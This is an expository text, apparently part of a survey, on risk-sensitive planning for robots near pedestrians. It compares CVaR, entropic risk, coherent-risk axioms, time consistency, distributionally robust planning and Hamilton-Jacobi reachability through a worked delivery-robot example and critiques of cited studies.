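$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_s(Z)\,ds = \min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\bigl[\max(Z-w,\,0)\bigr] \right\}.$$

The worst tenth of outcomes from going consists of the 2 per cent with a collision and another 8 per cent without one. Together, these average 200 seconds. The worst tenth averages 13 seconds for creeping and 8 for waiting, so the robot waits. Planners often use the second formula, in which $w$ is a trial threshold. For going, $w = 0$ gives 200 and $w = 100$ gives 280, so $w = 0$ is the right threshold of the two.

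Akella and colleagues suggest reading CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least VaR. This works for smooth distributions but not for a collision that either happens or doesn't. Going has a VaR of 0 and its cost is never below 0, so this reading would average over all outcomes and give a CVaR of 20 instead of 200.

*Entropic risk* is the exponential rule that control engineers took up in the 1970s:

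$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\!\left[e^{\theta Z}\right].$$

A larger $\theta$ makes the robot more cautious. It creeps at $\theta = 0.001$ and waits at $\theta = 0.005$, switching at about $\theta = 0.0027$. The mean-variance approximation is far too low at $\theta = 0.005$, where it gives the risk of going as 69 seconds instead of 275.

| Measure | Go | Creep | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 4 | 8 | Creep |
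| Mean-variance, $k = 0.001$ | 39.6 | 5.0 | 8 | Creep |
| Mean-variance, $k = 0.005$ | 118 | 9.0 | 8 | Wait |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0 | 3 | 8 | Go |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 200 | 13 | 8 | Wait |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.001$ | 33.8 | 4.7 | 8 | Creep |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.005$ | 275 | 30.5 | 8 | Wait |

Akella and colleagues also cover *entropic value at risk*, which combines the exponential with a tail share:

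$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{\theta>0} \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{E[e^{\theta Z}]}{\alpha}.$$

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is never lower than CVaR at the same $\alpha$, and it can be far higher. With $\alpha = 0.1$, EVaR is about 735 seconds for going and 435 seconds for creeping, although creeping leads to a collision only once in 1,000 meetings.

### What CVaR adds to a price on harm

Suppose an action has a fixed delay $d$ and a chance $p$ of a collision that costs $H$. As long as $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$,

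$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = d + p\,\frac{H}{\alpha}.$$

This is the average loss with the penalty for a collision raised from $H$ to $H/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the delivery robot behaves exactly like one that uses average loss with a collision penalty of 10,000 seconds. A robot that uses average loss waits whenever the penalty is above 5,000 seconds, so the delivery robot waits. In a case this simple, a designer could get the same behaviour by raising the penalty.

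CVaR behaves differently from a larger penalty on harm when harms vary in severity and the tail is narrow enough to separate them. A 10 per cent chance of a bump penalized as 100 seconds and a 1 per cent chance of an injury penalized as 1,000 seconds both average 10 seconds, and both have a CVaR of 100 seconds at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, CVaR is still 100 seconds for the bump but 1,000 seconds for the injury.

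CVaR also distinguishes between cases that a limit on probability treats alike. If a nudge has a cost of 50 seconds, a 1 per cent chance of one has a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, while the same chance of the injury has a CVaR of 100. A limit on CVaR can replace a limit on probability because CVaR is never below VaR, so a plan with $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le 0$ has at most an $\alpha$ chance of a cost above zero.

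### Six properties of a sensible measure

Majumdar and Pavone asked which risk measures a robot could reasonably use. They imagined an agency that demands a cash deposit before letting a robot operate, and listed six properties, or axioms, that the size of the deposit should have. In the table, $\rho(Z)$ is the deposit for a robot with random cost $Z$.

| Property | Requirement | Measures that lack it |
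|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | Mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z+c) = \rho(Z)+c$ for any fixed cost $c$ | None of the four |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(cZ) = c\,\rho(Z)$ for any $c \ge 0$ | Mean-variance, entropic risk |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z+Z') \le \rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ | Mean-variance, VaR, entropic risk |
| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(Z+Z') = \rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ if the two costs rise and fall together | Mean-variance, entropic risk |
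| Law invariance | $\rho(Z) = \rho(Z')$ if the two costs have the same distribution | None of the four |

The first four properties define a *coherent risk measure*. CVaR, the average and the worst case all have all six properties. Majumdar and Pavone say that mean-variance has only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a fixed delay to every outcome leaves the variance unchanged.

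Each property can be explained in terms of the deposit. If one car costs less than another in both sun and rain, its owner shouldn't have to deposit more. A certain toll of $5 should add $5 to the deposit, and counting in cents instead of dollars should multiply it by 100. The deposit for two robots together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails. If they always fail together, it should equal that sum. The deposit should depend only on the possible costs and their probabilities, not on which events cause them.

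Majumdar and Pavone use a small example to show what goes wrong without monotonicity. Four disturbances are equally likely. Depending on the disturbance, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but mean-variance with $k = 1$ gives it 3.75 and the second 3.44, because the second's costs have less spread. A robot using this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

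The same flaw seems more serious when a robot works near people. With $k = 0.005$, the setting at which the delivery robot waits, a 30 per cent chance of hitting someone scores 1,350 and a certain collision scores 1,000. If those were its only options, the robot would choose the certain collision because it has the lower score.

Their example against VaR has three outcomes:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
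|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first controller | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of the second controller | 1 | 1.99 | $10^{10}$ |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second 1.99, so a robot using VaR chooses the second, accepting a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

VaR lacks only subadditivity, which matters for a fleet of robots. Suppose two delivery robots each go when the person has a 0.3 chance of crossing, so each has a 0.06 chance of a collision. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each has a VaR of 0. If the collisions are independent, the chance of at least one is 11.6 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 1,000 seconds. A manager who checked the VaR of each robot separately would report no risk. CVaR is 600 seconds for each robot and 1,036 for the pair, which is less than the sum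 of 1,200.

Entropic risk fails differently, because the right value of its parameter $\theta$ depends on the unit of cost. If an engineer switches from seconds to minutes and leaves $\theta$ at 0.005, a robot that used to wait will creep forward.

Majumdar and Pavone take over a theorem from finance that identifies every measure with all six properties. Each is a mixture of CVaRs:

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\,\nu(d\alpha),$$

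where the weights $\nu$ add up to one. A designer could, for example, put weight $w$ on the worst tenth of outcomes and the rest on the average, which is CVaR at $\alpha = 1$. Creeping then scores $4 + 9w$, and the robot creeps if $w$ is below 0.44 and waits if it is above. CVaR is never lower than the average, so no mixture can be either. Any measure with all six properties therefore puts the risk of the ten-billion controller at two billion or more.

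### Doubts about the properties

Majumdar and Pavone are unsure that subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to every robot. They imagine a humanoid whose cost function adds the tilt of its torso to the error in its gaze. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is hard to say what a separate deposit for each would mean. They suggest that designers might drop or replace both properties for this kind of low-level control and keep them for higher-level decisions where a robot can spread its risks.

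Much of the appeal of these properties also comes from measuring costs in money, which Majumdar and Pavone assume explicitly because it gives risk a tangible meaning and could help with insurance. An injury has no market price, and some of the arguments are weaker without one. Positive homogeneity, for example, requires risk to scale in proportion to cost. This seems reasonable for converting dollars to cents, but it also means that an accident ten times as bad carries exactly ten times the risk. Someone who thinks that injuring ten people at once is more than ten times as bad as injuring one must include that in the costs, because the measure doesn't account for it.

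Law-invariant measures don't account for who bears the risk, which may be unfair. In the earlier example, the robot could keep left and endanger one pedestrian, keep right and endanger another, or toss a coin. All three options give the same distribution of costs, so any law-invariant measure rates them equally. It doesn't matter which of two identical cars the company has to repair, but a pedestrian may well mind always being the one at risk.

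Not every coherent measure is law invariant, and each can also be written as the highest average cost over a set of possible probability distributions. The six properties work best as tests for catching absurd choices. Mean-variance fails these tests badly enough to rule it out for robots working near people. The case against entropic risk is weaker, since an engineer can rescale $\theta$ whenever the unit changes.

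### Changing one's mind about risk

The six properties apply to a single gamble, but a robot near a person makes a series of decisions and learns between them. A measure with all six properties can still lead the robot to make decisions that contradict each other.

Suppose the delivery robot must choose between creeping and a detour with no chance of a collision. The detour takes 2 seconds if the person stays and 50 if they cross, because they then block the way back to the path. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, the figures are:

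| What the robot knows | Creep | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about intent beyond its belief | 13 | 50 |
| The person is crossing | 103 | 50 |
| The person is staying | 3 | 2 |

The robot now rates creeping as less risky. But whatever it learns about the person, it will then rate the detour as less risky.

A measure has *time consistency* if it rates one plan riskier than another now whenever it would do so in every later situation. CVaR lacks it because the worst tenth of outcomes changes as the robot learns. Before the robot knows the person's intent, a collision while creeping makes up 1 per cent of the worst tenth. Once the robot knows that the person is crossing, a collision makes up 10 per cent of it.

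Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example in which a plan's CVaR is acceptable in both situations that could follow, but unacceptable at the start. They warn that an inconsistent measure can make a robot deliberately seek losses, or judge that a plan meets a risk limit when it will break that limit however events turn out. They also ask for a *local property*, under which a robot's best decision shouldn't depend on events it already knows can't happen.

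Planners can restore consistency by applying the measure one stage at a time, starting from the end:

$$\rho_k = Z_k + \rho\bigl(Z_{k+1} + \rho(Z_{k+2} + \cdots)\bigr).$$

Under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. The delivery robot first takes the CVaR of each action for each intent, then the CVaR of those results over its belief. If the person crosses, going has a 0.2 chance of a collision, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all collisions and the CVaR is 1,000. If the person stays, the CVaR is 0. Crossing has a probability of exactly 0.1, so it makes up the entire worst tenth of the belief, and the nested CVaR of going is 1,000, up from 200. Creeping rises from 13 to 103. The detour stays at 50, so the robot now prefers it both before and after learning the intent.

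The average and the worst case come out the same with or without nesting. So does entropic risk, because the logarithm from the inner stage cancels the exponential in the outer one:

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\!\left[e^{\theta \cdot \frac{1}{\theta}\log E[e^{\theta Z}\mid i]}\right] = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E\!\left[e^{\theta Z}\right].$$

Here $i$ is the person's intent. Entropic risk is automatically consistent, but it does not satisfy positive homogeneity or either rule for adding risks.

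### A readable number or a consistent one

The ordinary CVaR for creeping, 13 seconds, is easy to explain as the average cost of the worst tenth of meetings, and a regulator with enough records could check it. The nested CVaR, 103 seconds, is the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes within the worst tenth of intents, which nobody is likely to find natural. In this example it equals the ordinary CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$.

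Every further stage can narrow the tail again. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten stages, the result may depend on only the worst ten-billionth of possible futures, which in practice amounts to worst-case planning. The result also depends on how the designer divides up time, because halving the length of a step doubles the number of stages. This can make the robot more cautious even though the person is no more dangerous.

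A designer can offset this by using a wider tail at each stage. With two stages and $\alpha = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ at each, the nested figures return to 200 and 13. The figures match exactly only because things can go wrong in just one way, when the person crosses and is then hit. With more complicated risks, the adjustment is approximate.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures for a series of decisions, but they accept that these are harder to interpret and leave open whether a measure can be both consistent over time and easy to understand. A workable compromise is to plan with the nested measure, then simulate the finished policy and report the ordinary CVaR of whole journeys. The robot then keeps to its plans, and the regulator gets a figure it can interpret. But the planner hasn't minimised that figure, so the robot may be slower than the regulator would have required.

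### Entropic risk in a crowd

*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) used entropic risk to steer a robot through crowds. A neural network, Trajectron++, predicted 30 possible trajectories for each person. Ten times a second, the robot looked for a small change to its current plan that would lower the entropic risk over the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers preferred this measure to CVaR and chance constraints because it was quick to compute with forecasts that branch into several possibilities. They acknowledge that it gives no statistical assurance of safety.

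Researchers simulated a robot in three recorded street scenes with 8, 16 and 95 pedestrians, running each 100 times with the risk parameter at 0, which gives the plain average, and at 1. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot. At the higher, more cautious setting, the robot's closest distance to anyone varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation 11 to 12 per cent lower in the two quieter scenes and 24 per cent lower in the busiest. In the busiest scene, the robot also kept farther from people overall at this setting, but it couldn't get near its goal.

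A smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean greater safety, since a robot that always passed people at the same uncomfortably short distance would have no spread at all. The result does fit the formula, which penalises variance almost directly when $\theta$ is small.

A second test gives a better reason to use the measure. Nishimura and colleagues had a simulated person and the robot approach the same crossing point, and varied either the risk parameter or the height and width of the collision penalty. Increasing any of the three kept the robot farther from the person, but only the risk parameter consistently made it more likely to give way instead of crossing in front. They conclude that the penalty adjusts how closely the robot passes, while the risk parameter changes the kind of interaction it has with the person. The test used one scenario and one simple model of a walker, so the distinction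 may not hold generally.

They also tested the robot among five real people, with five runs at each setting. When the forecasts ignored how people react to the robot, the robot was unsafe at a setting of 0 and too conservative at 1. When the forecasts included those reactions, it had no collisions at either setting and did best on average at 1. Better predictions seem to have mattered at least as much as the risk measure, though five runs per setting are too few to measure the difference.

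These experiments measured how bad an outcome was by adding squared distance from a planned path, control effort and a penalty that peaked at 100 when the robot was on top of a person. None of these is money, so the argument from cash deposits is of little help in deciding how to combine them.

The robot also had only 30 sampled futures per person, so a rare one could be missing. Planners that average over sampled scenarios have the same problem, but it matters more for a tail measure, which depends on the outcomes most likely to be missing.

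### Tail risk under a hidden state

In a POMDP, the planner can apply CVaR in more than one place. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compare three, writing $c$ for the cost of a step, $b$ for the present belief and $b'$ for the next:

| Where the planner applies CVaR | Formula | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| To the total | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\bigr]$ | A bad journey |
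| To the next belief | $V(b) = c(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V(b')]$ | Learning bad news |
| To the present state | $V(b) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[c(x,a)] + \gamma\,E[V(b')]$ | Being in danger already without knowing it |

The first is easy to interpret, but the planner must track the whole distribution of total costs, which makes working backwards intractable. The second is the nested version that the same researchers used in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), which still averages the cost of the present step over the belief. The third, their new proposal, takes the worst share of the states $x$ that the robot might be in now and averages over the future.

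When the third version is applied to hidden intent, the robot acts as if the worst plausible intent were true. Suppose each action is scored by its average cost under each intent, so going scores 200 if the person crosses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a belief of 0.1 in crossing, crossing makes up the whole worst tenth of the belief, and the three actions score 200, 13 and 8. These scores stay the same at any higher belief, so the robot treats someone with a 10 per cent chance of crossing the same as someone who is certain to cross.

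The new version changes only the cost calculation, so engineers can keep the existing fast planners for average cost. It also has better guarantees. With the nested version, the bound on the planner's estimation error grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at every step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps it is far too loose to be useful. In the new version, that bound doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and a factor of $1/\alpha$ appears only once, in a separate bound on the error from representing the belief by a finite number of samples.

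Pariente and Indelman tested the idea in four simulated tasks without people, using two existing search programs, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW. They ran each program with average cost, with CVaR applied to the next belief, and with CVaR applied to the present state, but didn't test CVaR applied to the total. They ran each combination 500 times with $\alpha = 0.1$. In a pursuit task, each step in a danger zone earned 10 points with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so entering a zone doesn't change the average cost. With POMCPOW, the average-cost planner spent about 4 steps per run in the danger zones, compared with 0.04 for the new version. Both always reached the goal.

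A second task, in which the robot had to push an object past an obstacle, shows what such caution can cost.

| Search program | CVaR applied to | Collisions per run | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | Nothing (average cost) | 2.79 | 64% |
| POMCPOW | Next belief | 2.18 | 71% |
| POMCPOW | Present state | 1.66 | 33% |
| PFT-DPW | Nothing (average cost) | 2.83 | 68% |
| PFT-DPW | Next belief | 3.60 | 59% |
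| PFT-DPW | Present state | 1.78 | 27% |

The new version cut collisions by about 40 per cent but reached the goal at most half as often. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of $\alpha$ in a task where the robot must go near danger to make progress. The search program evidently also matters, because with POMCPOW and the same $\alpha$, the nested version had fewer collisions than the average-cost planner and reached the goal more often, while with PFT-DPW it did worse on both counts.

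The researchers tuned and scored every planner on the quantity that their new version minimises, which favours that version. They also allowed four seconds of planning per step, which is much too slow for a robot near a person at a kerb. They warn that guarding against risk at each step separately may understate the risk of a whole journey when costs at different steps are strongly linked. Hidden intent creates such a link, since someone who means to block the robot is a danger at every step.

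### Scoring sampled futures

A robot can use CVaR without solving a POMDP. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) gives a robot a short list of ways a nearby obstacle might be moving, such as standing still, holding its speed, yielding or pushing ahead. The robot updates its belief over the list by Bayes' rule and uses that belief to sample possible futures. It scores each available velocity by average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of risk, where risk grows as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. A separate safety filter checks the chosen velocity against the obstacles' current motion and can replace it.

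Han and Zhu address a mistake that a robot makes before any danger is visible. The robot enters a gap that is clear now but that a moving obstacle will soon close, and by the time it gets a warning it can only brake or collide. They argue that averaging over futures can hide the few in which the gap closes. Using only the worst sampled future gives rare futures too much weight, since a single outlier can stop the robot. With $N$ samples, CVaR ranges from the average at $\alpha = 1$ to the worst sample at $\alpha = 1/N$.

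The experiments support the whole system much better than they support CVaR. Han and Zhu ran each planner 60 times in simulated bottlenecks. With CVaR and the filter, the robot reached its goal in every run. With the average in place of CVaR and the same filter, it collided once, which is too small a difference to mean much. With CVaR but no filter, it collided 28 times and reached the goal only 11 times. The paper describes both CVaR and the filter as central to the gains, but on these figures most of the gains came from the filter.

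On a public benchmark that the researchers hadn't designed, two long-established planners succeeded in 97 and 93 per cent of runs under the official rules, while the researchers' planner succeeded in 80 per cent. Their planner also took about half a second per decision. The tests involved no people or physical robots.

### Choosing alpha

For rare collisions, raising the penalty for harm, $H$, has the same effect as lowering $\alpha$ by the same factor, so a designer has to set them together. If one engineer raises $H$ tenfold and another, perhaps unaware of the change, lowers $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1, the robot will treat such a collision as a hundred times as bad as before.

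A smaller $\alpha$ isn't always safer. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the worst thousandth of outcomes consists entirely of collisions for both going and creeping, so going scores 1,000 and creeping scores 1,003. The robot would still wait if it could, but if it had to move, it would go rather than creep, because creeping adds 3 seconds and the measure no longer reflects that going is 20 times as likely to hit someone. To avoid this, $\alpha$ must be well above the collision probabilities that the robot needs to tell apart.

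The entropic parameter is harder still to choose. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) repeats the economist Matthew Rabin's objection that a little caution about moderate losses implies absurd caution about large ones. At $\theta = 0.005$, an even chance of losing 100 seconds or nothing counts as a loss of 56 seconds, only slightly more than the average of 50. At the same setting, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 seconds counts as 3,618 seconds, so the robot would accept an hour's delay to avoid a risk that averages 5 seconds. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would count the same risk as 50 seconds.

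One way to choose a risk measure is to infer it from how people behave. Singh and colleagues had ten people in a driving simulator follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car held its course, accelerated or braked, with a probability of 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. The researchers inferred a cost function and a coherent risk measure from one minute of each person's driving, then used them to predict another minute. They compared these predictions with those of a model that assumed people minimise average cost.

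The ten drivers differed a great deal. One stayed about six car-lengths back and drove as if the probability that the leader would brake was between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was actually 0.3. Another stayed about three car-lengths back and drove much as the average-cost model predicted. Allowing for attitudes to risk reduced the error in predicted following distance for all ten, by 2.6 to 22 per cent and by about 11 per cent on average. The most cautious drivers showed the largest reductions. For the driver six car-lengths back, the risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse, but only when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

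Predicting a separate minute of driving is a fair test because a more flexible model doesn't automatically do better on it. Singh and colleagues also argue that adjusting the cost function can't replace a risk measure. For the most cautious driver, both models learned nearly the same cost weights, but the risk-sensitive one predicted much better. This evidence is narrower than the claim, because both cost functions used the same six hand-picked features, and a different set might have captured some of the caution.

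Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could adopt a measure learned this way. The method predicts how a person will behave around risk, but it doesn't settle how much risk a robot should take. The ten drivers differed in their attitudes to risk, so a designer would have to decide whose to copy. They were also risking a simulated crash in their own car, so a delivery company that wanted to know how much risk pedestrians would accept from its robots would need to study pedestrians.

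## Worst-case planning and distrust of one's own probabilities

CVaR and related measures all rely on the robot's own probabilities. The 0.1 chance that the person at the kerb will cross might come from thousands of recordings made at that kerb, or from a network that was trained on pedestrians in another city and has never been tested in this one. An average, a limit on probability and a CVaR all treat the 0.1 the same way in both cases.

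Economists call a gamble with known probabilities *risk* and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

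The choices make sense if people rate each bet by its lowest chance of winning over every mix the urn might hold. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Majumdar and Pavone note that several recent theories of human choice have this form.

### A range instead of a number

A robot can apply the same rule to costs. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions that might be true, and the robot picks the action whose highest expected cost over the set is lowest:

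$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[C(a)].$$

This is *distributionally robust* planning. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot is confident only that the chance of crossing lies between 0.05 and 0.6.

| Action | Expected cost at 0.05 | Expected cost at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 120 |
| Creep | 3.5 | 9 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 |

The worst figures are 120, 9 and 8, so the robot waits. With a single estimate of 0.1, it would have crept. Only the upper end of the range affects the choice, because no action has a lower figure when the person crosses than when they don't. The robot waits whenever the upper end is above 0.5.

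A designer might object that waiting saves only 1 second over creeping if the chance is 0.6, but loses 4.5 seconds if it is 0.05. A different rule for the same range is to measure how far each action falls short of the best one at each probability, then choose the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under that rule the robot creeps, so distrust of a probability doesn't by itself settle how cautious to be.

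A robot that holds a range of probabilities can still learn, by applying Bayes' rule to each one. Suppose, as before, that 60 per cent of people who mean to cross turn their heads, and 20 per cent of those who don't mean to cross do so. If the person doesn't turn, the range for the probability that they mean to cross falls to between 0.03 and 0.43. The worst expected loss from creeping is now 7.3 seconds, so the robot creeps.

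The set can also contain every distribution that matches a few known facts. Suppose people at this kerb move forward 0.2 metres on average while the robot passes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the robot would hit anyone who moved a full metre. If the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 1 in 32,000. Among all distributions with the same average and spread, the highest chance is

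$$\frac{1}{1+k^2} = \frac{1}{17} \approx 5.9\%,$$

where $k = 4$ is the number of standard deviations between the average and one metre. In the distribution that reaches this figure, 16 people in 17 shuffle forward 15 centimetres and the other one steps out a metre. That is roughly what a pavement looks like when most people mean to stay and a few mean to cross. Hidden intent tends to produce clusters, so the bell curve is the less believable assumption here.

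### Tail risk as a form of distrust

Distributional robustness and tail risk turn out to be closely related. Akella and colleagues state the theorem that connects them: every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of distributions,

$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[Z].$$

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the robot believes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance of a collision can rise from 0.02 to 0.2 if the robot goes, which gives an average of 200 seconds, and from 0.001 to 0.01 if it creeps, which gives 13 seconds. Averaging the worst tenth of outcomes gave the same figures earlier. The robot can therefore be described either as trusting its probabilities and caring about the worst tenth of outcomes, or as caring about the average and suspecting that any of its probabilities could be ten times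 too low.

For EVaR, the set contains every distribution $Q$ whose relative entropy from the robot's own distribution $P$, $\sum Q \log(Q/P)$, is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance of a collision while going can rise from 0.02 to about 0.74, which is why EVaR rated going at 735 seconds.

The theorem requires that any outcome to which the robot gives zero probability also have zero probability in every distribution in the set. A coherent measure therefore protects against wrong probabilities for the intents the robot has listed, but not against an intent missing from the list. Uber's software in Tempe gave bicycles no goal of crossing the road, so a tail measure computed from those goals would have ignored a crossing at every setting of $\alpha$.

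CVaR also treats every probability as equally doubtful. An engineer may have measured the robot's braking thousands of times but only be guessing whether people will cross. Using a range for the chance of crossing applies the doubt to that guess and not to the braking data. This gives up law invariance, the property that two gambles with the same estimated odds carry the same risk, because a loss that depends on the brakes is now rated differently from one that depends on the person. Majumdar and Pavone want robots to have this property, but they accept that some distributionally robust measures lack it. Ellsberg's bettors violate it too. When a robot's knowledge is this uneven, law invariance seems easier to give up than the ability to doubt some probabilities more than others.

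### Planning without probabilities

A designer who trusts no probability at all can plan for anything the person is physically able to do. The *reachable set* is every position the person could get to within a given time. It requires a limit on their speed but no list of goals. For someone who can set off in any direction at 1.6 metres a second, it grows like this:

| Time ahead | Farthest distance | Area of the set |
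|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 2 m² |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 8 m² |
| 2 s | 3.2 m | 32 m² |
| 5 s | 8 m | 201 m² |

The area a person could reach grows with the square of the time. The crowd simulations in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* put up to 200 people in a 50-metre square. If those people were placed at random, their reachable sets would cover about 92 per cent of the square after two seconds, and a robot that had to avoid them all would have almost nowhere to go. This is one cause of the freezing robot problem.

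The set does include people a predictor misses, such as someone who walks quickly towards a goal the predictor doesn't list. A Boltzmann model with a low $\beta$ can badly underestimate how far that person will get.

### A game against the person's worst action

Keeping clear of the whole reachable set is more cautious than it needs to be, because the robot can react as the person moves. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* takes account of this by treating the meeting as a game. The robot tries to keep the two apart, and the model has the person do whatever brings them together. Let $\ell(x)$ be the gap between them in state $x$, with a negative value for a collision. The value function is the closest they will come before some final time $T$ if both play as well as possible:

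$$V(x,t) = \max_{\text{robot}}\ \min_{\text{person}}\ \min_{s \in [t,T]} \ell(x_s).$$

If $V$ is positive, the robot has an answer to anything the person can do. Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a widely used way of computing such sets for games in 2005. In the version for avoiding a collision, $V$ solves

$$\min\Bigl\{\ell(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

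Here $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the robot and the person, and $f$ gives the resulting rate of change of the state. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the present gap. The second keeps $V$ constant while both sides act optimally, until $V$ equals the present gap. A computer solves the equation backwards from $T$ on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion, so the exact method suits one robot and one person much better than a crowd.

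In a straight line the answer fits in one formula. Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a person at speed $v$ and can only brake, at a rate $a$. The person's worst action is to walk at the robot at speed $w$, and the robot needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. If the present gap is $s$, then

$$V = s - \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{wv}{a}.$$

With $v = 1.5$ m/s, $a = 1.5$ m/s² and $w = 1.6$ m/s, the robot is safe as long as the gap is above 2.35 metres. This formula counts contact only while the robot is moving. Without that restriction no state would be safe, because a person can always walk into a stopped robot.

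A *safety filter* uses $V$ to supervise another planner. While $V$ is positive, the filter passes on the planner's chosen action. When $V$ reaches zero, it substitutes the best action in the game, which here is braking. The filter works the same way whether the planner minimises an average or a CVaR, or is a neural network that nobody can inspect. If the person at the kerb stands still, the robot brakes at 2.35 metres but doesn't have to stop there, because slowing down raises $V$ again. It can continue at 1.1 m/s when the gap is 1.6 metres and at 0.76 m/s when it is 1 metre.

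Filters of this kind can brake abruptly because they do nothing until the last moment. A *control barrier function* avoids this by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds one for robot arms from the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person during braking, because the present distance can be much larger. The calculation assumes that the person's acceleration towards the arm stays constant during braking and relies on a fixed allowance to absorb the error, so the guarantee holds only if that allowance is large enough.

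### Leaving out unlikely actions

Full reachable sets ignore everything the robot has observed about the person, and they make robots inefficient. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, looked for a middle course. Their robot keeps a belief about the person's goal and uses it only to sort actions into likely and unlikely. At each imagined step, the person may take any action whose probability under the current belief is at least a threshold $\delta$:

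$$\mathcal{U}(z) = \{u_H : P(u_H \mid z) \ge \delta\}.$$

The state $z$ contains both the person's position and the robot's belief, so each step the robot imagines the person taking changes which actions count as likely at the next step. The robot treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and uses them to compute the reachable set.

In the invented example, suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 3$, a belief of 0.1 that the person intends to cross, and a threshold of 0.1. Standing still has a probability of 0.82, a step forward 0.14 and a step back 0.04, so the robot drops the step back. If the person steps forward, the belief in crossing rises to 0.70 and another forward step has a probability of 0.67, so the set includes someone who walks straight across. But if the person stands still for one step, the belief in crossing falls to 0.006 and a forward step has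 a probability of only 0.05, so the robot drops it. The set therefore leaves out anyone who hesitates and then crosses, which people at kerbs often do. A threshold of 0.04 would include them, but at the kerb it would not rule out any of the three actions.

Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold makes the set overly optimistic. They prove that the set contains every position the person could reach through likely actions, provided that any action likely for the person's true goal is also likely under the robot's belief. This is a much weaker requirement than having accurate probabilities.

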